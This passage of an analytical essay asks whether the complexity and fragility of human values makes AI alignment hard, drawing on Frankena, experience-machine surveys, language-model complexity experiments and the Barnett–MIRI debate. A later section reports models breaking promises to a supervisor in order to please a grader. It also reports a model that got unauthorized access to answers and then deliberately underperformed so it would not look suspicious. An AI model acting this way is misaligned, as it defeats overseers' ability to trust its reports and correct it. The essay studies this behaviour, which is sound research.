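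These rules do shorten Frankena's list. The rule for virtue removes several items at once, but applying it requires already knowing what the other goods are. The rule about matching a mind to the world would not obviously help anyone judge a song or a friendship.

Hedonism's rule, "maximize pleasure," seems to need no table of standards, but *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) shows how much depends on the definition of pleasure. The paper cites research that describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A very powerful machine told to maximize this gloss in humans might rewire us to feel perfect bliss while lying motionless on the ground. If its programmers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal, it might build trillions of tiny minds with the signal turned up, much like the AI in Arbital's dialogue. A hedonist would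 want to know whether those minds feel anything.

Hedonism has the best chance of being short both as a stated principle and as a full specification. If pleasure is a single quality with a compact physical description, the specification might be short too. Muehlhauser and Helm object that almost nobody would want the resulting world. Their objection is to hedonism's truth, not its length, and it rests on the same kind of intuition as Arbital's example of the brains set to maximum happiness.

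Frankena's theory would be much harder to write down, because a machine would need instructions for what to do when contentment conflicts with achievement, or peace with adventure, and Frankena leaves this to each person. "Let people work it out for themselves" is a short instruction, but the machine in Arbital's thesis couldn't use it, because that machine has to act without further data from humans.

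The number of basic goods therefore doesn't determine how long a specification of value must be, since a single good could take volumes to describe and eighteen crisply defined goods could fit on a few pages.

### What people choose

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would want on reflection, and experimenters have asked some people what they would want. Most of the experiments use a case that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers took the case as a decisive objection to hedonism.

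Most people do refuse the experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84 percent) preferred reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as worrying that the machine might malfunction.

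In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment. He told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave, with 24 students in each version. When told that in real life they were in a maximum security prison, 87 percent preferred to stay in the machine. When told that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 percent did. He concluded that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real, which psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, repeats the argument and adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

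The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only 13 percent chose reality in the reversed case, without mentioning that this figure comes from the prison version. The Monaco figure is more telling, because half of the students turned down a very pleasant real life. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that status quo bias now favours the machine, so the reversed case is no more neutral than the original.

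Weijers tried to remove status quo bias with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55 percent of the students thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, roughly 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's case. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to evening out the status quo. On these figures, status quo bias is only part of the explanation.

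Boris would be much happier in the machine, so people could choose it for him and still think reality matters. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them. This time 73 (90 percent) chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because participants weren't given the option of answering that the lives were equally good. This objection seems overstated, since participants had to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that people may approve of the real life on moral grounds, because it does something for the world, although the instructions told them to consider only what was best for Boris.

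Reality may also matter to people largely because other people are in it. In a survey of 140 Americans by Weijers, 42 percent said accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. The figure was 68 percent among another 101 who read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. This suggests that many who refuse care more about keeping real relationships than about contact with reality in general.

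*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) comes closest to testing Yudkowsky's pill, by comparing the machine with an "experience pill". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 percent of participants would accept the machine and 53 percent would take the pill, perhaps because a pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive. If so, Stock's reaction is about as common as Yudkowsky's.

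The studies suggest that most people care about something besides how their lives feel, and that many would give it up for enough pleasure. This is as consistent with Frankena's two features as it is with Yudkowsky's many values. It does not refute Sidgwick, who granted that people have such preferences but denied that these preferences survive reflection. Experiments about one or two extra goods also cannot show that there are eighteen.

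Surveys of values cover more of the list. Since the early 1990s, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and colleagues have asked people in dozens of countries to rate values as guiding principles in their lives. The answers tend to fall into ten groups: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. These groups differ along two main dimensions: self-interest versus concern for others, and openness to change versus preserving things as they are.

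Several of the groups resemble items on Frankena's list, including pleasure, achievement, novelty, freedom and security. The surveys therefore give some support to the claim on the LessWrong and Arbital pages that many cultures value such things, but they do not show that people value them for their own sake. Someone may rate security highly as a guiding principle because it makes everything else possible, and a hedonist may rate benevolence highly as a means to pleasure.

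The two dimensions summarize which values tend to go together in people's ratings. They don't define those values, so they aren't the few principles that a reductionist wants. If we know that someone puts concern for others far above self-interest, we can guess that they rate helpfulness highly, but we still don't know what they would count as help.

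## The case that complexity matters little if machines can learn values

### Short for a reader who knows the words

How long a specification of value needs to be depends on what its reader already knows. Frankena's list takes under a hundred words, and anyone who knows English gets a fair idea of what he meant by friendship, justice and wisdom. A computer with no information about human life would need someone to supply the meanings of those words. Some writers on AI therefore accept that human values contain a great deal of information but deny that this makes a good AI hard to build. A machine that has learned from human writing may already hold most of the information, so its developers need to add only the rest.

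The relevant measure is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something when the program can use another source whose length isn't counted. A telephone directory is long, but someone who has last year's edition needs only a short list of changes to reproduce this year's.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It defines a task T by its possible questions, how often each comes up, and a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of the task, C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average. C(T_δ | θ) is that length when the program can also use θ, the weights of a trained model. The difference is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

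Nobody can compute these shortest lengths, for the same reason that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The researchers instead wrote short programs and measured how well they worked, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. One program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the open model Olmo3-32B on school maths problems to 72.2 percent. Without such help, the models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. The program is slightly smaller than Frankena's list, which has about 600 characters.

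The last improvements can require far longer programs. After pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge collection of text, a smaller model called SmolLM3 kept improving on the same problems until the programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Once developers had trained the models further to be useful assistants, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference.

The experiments covered maths, translation and following instructions, but not values. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but there is no agreed rule for scoring futures. The results make it plausible that a short text could pick out human values for a trained model. They also show that the length needed depends on how good the result has to be, so a few hundred bytes might be enough for a passable version of human values but far too few for an exact one.

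None of this contradicts Arbital's thesis, which covers only an AI that has to act without further data from humans. Arbital also concludes from the complexity of value that an AI will have to learn values or work out what people mean, so the disagreement is about how hard that is.

### From wishes to language models

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates how hard it is to specify values. In its story, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome you specify happen. It doesn't accept English, so you select your mother from a photograph and ask for her to be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body out. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You also care about her health, her state of mind and perhaps the family dog, and you can't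 foresee which of these the device will harm. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, questioned this kind of example in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She pointed out that the usual stories have one person writing down a description of value and forgetting something large, such as consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and leaving out the nostrils. A machine that learns from pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but most of the faces it generates look very much like faces. Grace expected a machine that learned about human flourishing from many examples to come much closer than a handwritten description. She thought even a handwritten description might be fairly good if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

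A commenter on Grace's post objected that an AI trying to maximize its score would find and exploit errors in its model of morality. This weakens the comparison with faces, because a program that generates typical faces stays close to its examples, while one that searches for the image a face detector rates highest may find something that is not a face. Grace's analogy is therefore more reassuring about an AI that imitates good outcomes than about one that searches for the best outcome.

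Four years later, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened the older case for difficulty. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) replied to Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky founded. By Barnett's account, they had expected two separate difficulties. Developers would have to specify a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would, and then make an AI pursue it.

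Barnett thought that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, had shown the specification problem to be easier than MIRI expected. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their words were imprecise. He expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. The answers could then serve as the specification. Barnett distinguished giving such answers from understanding human values, because an AI that understood our values might still lie about them or say nothing.

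He also gave evidence that MIRI had expected specification to be difficult. In a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Current models seldom make this kind of mistake with everyday requests. For example, a model asked to rescue someone from a fire would not suggest blowing up the building.

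One objection is that an average person's judgement isn't good enough for a machine with enormous power. Barnett replied that the story of the burning building asks only for the judgements that "you would make", not those of an ideally wise person. That is a fair reading. But people make ordinary judgements about fairly ordinary situations, and a powerful AI might produce outcomes unlike anything people have had to judge. A machine's good answers about fires and cauldrons are weaker evidence of how well it would judge those outcomes.

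### Knowing what people want and wanting it

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his story, saying he had never thought a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the complexity matters because what we need the machine to want is complex. On this view, GPT-4's answers are evidence of the model's knowledge of human values rather than of its goals.

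People can know why evolution favoured sex without disapproving of contraceptives. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes uses this example to argue that working out the intended goal is not enough, and that developers must also build the AI to pursue it. Soares thought most of the difficulty lay in directing a powerful mind at any chosen goal.

Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might not care about human values. About a year later he restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as the user intended. He thought this was evidence against the old picture of an AI that takes a badly worded goal literally and pursues it to an extreme.

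Both sides could be right, since one is talking mainly about specifying a goal and the other about getting an AI to adopt it. But MIRI's reply makes Frankena's list less important. If nobody can direct a powerful AI at a chosen goal, a hedonist who wants it to maximize pleasure has the same problem as a pluralist with eighteen goods or someone who only wants diamonds. Complexity adds to the problem only if complex goals are harder to instil than simple ones. They may be, if training tends to produce the simplest goal that scores well, but which goal is simplest for a trained model depends partly on what it has already learned.

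### What training leaves undecided

Arbital gives another reason why learning might fail. Suppose it takes 1,000 bytes to describe what we value. The examples an AI learns from might settle only 950 of them, because nothing in the examples depends on the other 50. For instance, every happy person in the examples might also be conscious. An AI that learned from them could count an imitation of a happy person that isn't conscious as just as good, even though it got every example right.

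This kind of error is common in simpler systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A game-playing program that its developers rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, and a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

Language models may have a more troublesome version of the same ambiguity. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or what the grader rewards, and its behaviour would be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

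Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers put this information in training documents because a model that reads it in a prompt may disbelieve it, or may recognize a test and choose whatever will look good. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

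They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

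The researchers found a similar result beyond promises, in 14 coding tests that set the grader's preferences about coding style against those of users or developers. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers also compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader supposedly wanted, and the version trained to cheat shifted 86.

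The broken promises support Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and wanting. The model had learned from the documents what OpenAI's leadership preferred, and the late version often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before siding with the grader. The complexity of value can't explain this, because keeping a promise is about as simple as any moral requirement. So the experiment also supports the view that complexity is not the main obstacle, but it doesn't support Barnett's optimism about the obstacles that remain.

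The experiment is weaker evidence about the models people use, since the researchers deliberately chose versions without safety training. The documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. But similar behaviour has turned up outside the experiment. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It had reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

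Such behaviour also complicates Barnett's proposal to use a model's answers as the specification of value. Arbital's editors warned in 2016 that an AI which gives surprisingly good moral answers has probably learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. That warning is too strong for language models, because their good answers have an obvious source in the human writing they learned from. But Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized a test and sided with users because they predicted that graders would reward it. A good answer could therefore come from good values or from seeking graders' approval. More varied training may not remove the second motive, since a model that correctly predicts what graders will reward will still score well.

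### When a small error matters

How close an AI's values must be to ours depends on whether value is fragile, meaning that a specification with a small part missing or wrong may yield almost no value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our dislike of repeating the same thing. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Adventure and novelty share a single line on Frankena's list, so in this example losing one line out of eighteen ruins the future. Yudkowsky thinks that more than one value is like this, but does not think that all of them are.

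We can't judge from the length of the list whether he is right. Suppose all eighteen goods contribute separately and equally to the best possible future, and none can count against a future. An AI that leaves out one good and maximizes the other seventeen will achieve at least as much of those seventeen as the best possible future would contain, so it will lose at most one eighteenth of the value, or about 6 percent. If instead each good is worthless without all the others, leaving out any one of them loses all the value.

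A short list can be fragile too. Frankena held that no experience is good without some satisfaction, so an AI that ignored satisfaction would produce nothing good, even if the activities it arranged were excellent. The 6 percent limit also fails if neglecting a good can produce something bad. An AI with no concern for justice might create terrible injustice, which is worse than an absence of justice.

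In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) looks for a more general argument. He says the closest he has seen is extremal Goodhart, a version of the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Two slightly different sets of values may agree about all the options people normally face. But a very powerful AI can search through far more options, including many extremely strange ones, and the two sets may disagree about those. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong values might then be no better by the right ones than an option picked at random.

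Carlsmith does not consider this conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that nothing in it is specific to machines. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine, and Yudkowsky gives both as examples of futures that have lost their value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering, so their ideal universe might be empty. If any small difference in values is enough to make a future worthless, most people's ideal futures are worthless to one another.

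Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Frankena expected even people who accepted every item on his list to rank and arrange the items differently. But Carlsmith thinks that many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable even in a very powerful person, and it is an open question which differences would be tolerable in an AI.

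Fragility also matters less if people can correct an AI's mistakes. Grace observed that the examples usually assume an AI that takes over the world suddenly and keeps its original values forever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually, she argued, what matters is how fast people can correct them relative to how fast their influence grows. The world already contains corporations and political processes that don't share broad human values, though laws and social pressure partly restrain them. She found this alarming, but it was not obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse.

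Her argument works only if AI systems let people correct them, and Arbital's editors say that an AI would need to want this. A willingness to accept correction might be easier to specify than everything on Frankena's list, but developers still have to instil it. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange motives could still turn down chances to take power. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this with machines smarter than we are.

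### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai suggests in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that only a few of our desires would go on demanding more resources. If he is right, an AI that had learned the other desires slightly wrong could still create a good future, but a slight error about one of those few might affect almost everything.

We don't know which desires can be satisfied and which have no limit. The desire for esteem might be satisfied by a few hundred admirers, while the desire for knowledge might have no limit. Dai noted that perfectly rational agents with full knowledge of their own preferences could picture the future they wanted, but was unsure what such a future would look like. Even if only a few desires shape the future, it need not be simple, because a simple desire can have complicated results. For instance, a desire for endless novelty takes few words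 to state but would never produce the same thing twice.

Carlsmith considers a similar idea when he asks why people with different values might still be safe for one another. Perhaps their selfish desires are satisfied once they have enough, so other people's desires can be met too. He regards this as a convenient assumption about people that still needs evidence, but adds that if it does help, developers might try to give AI systems desires that can also be satisfied.
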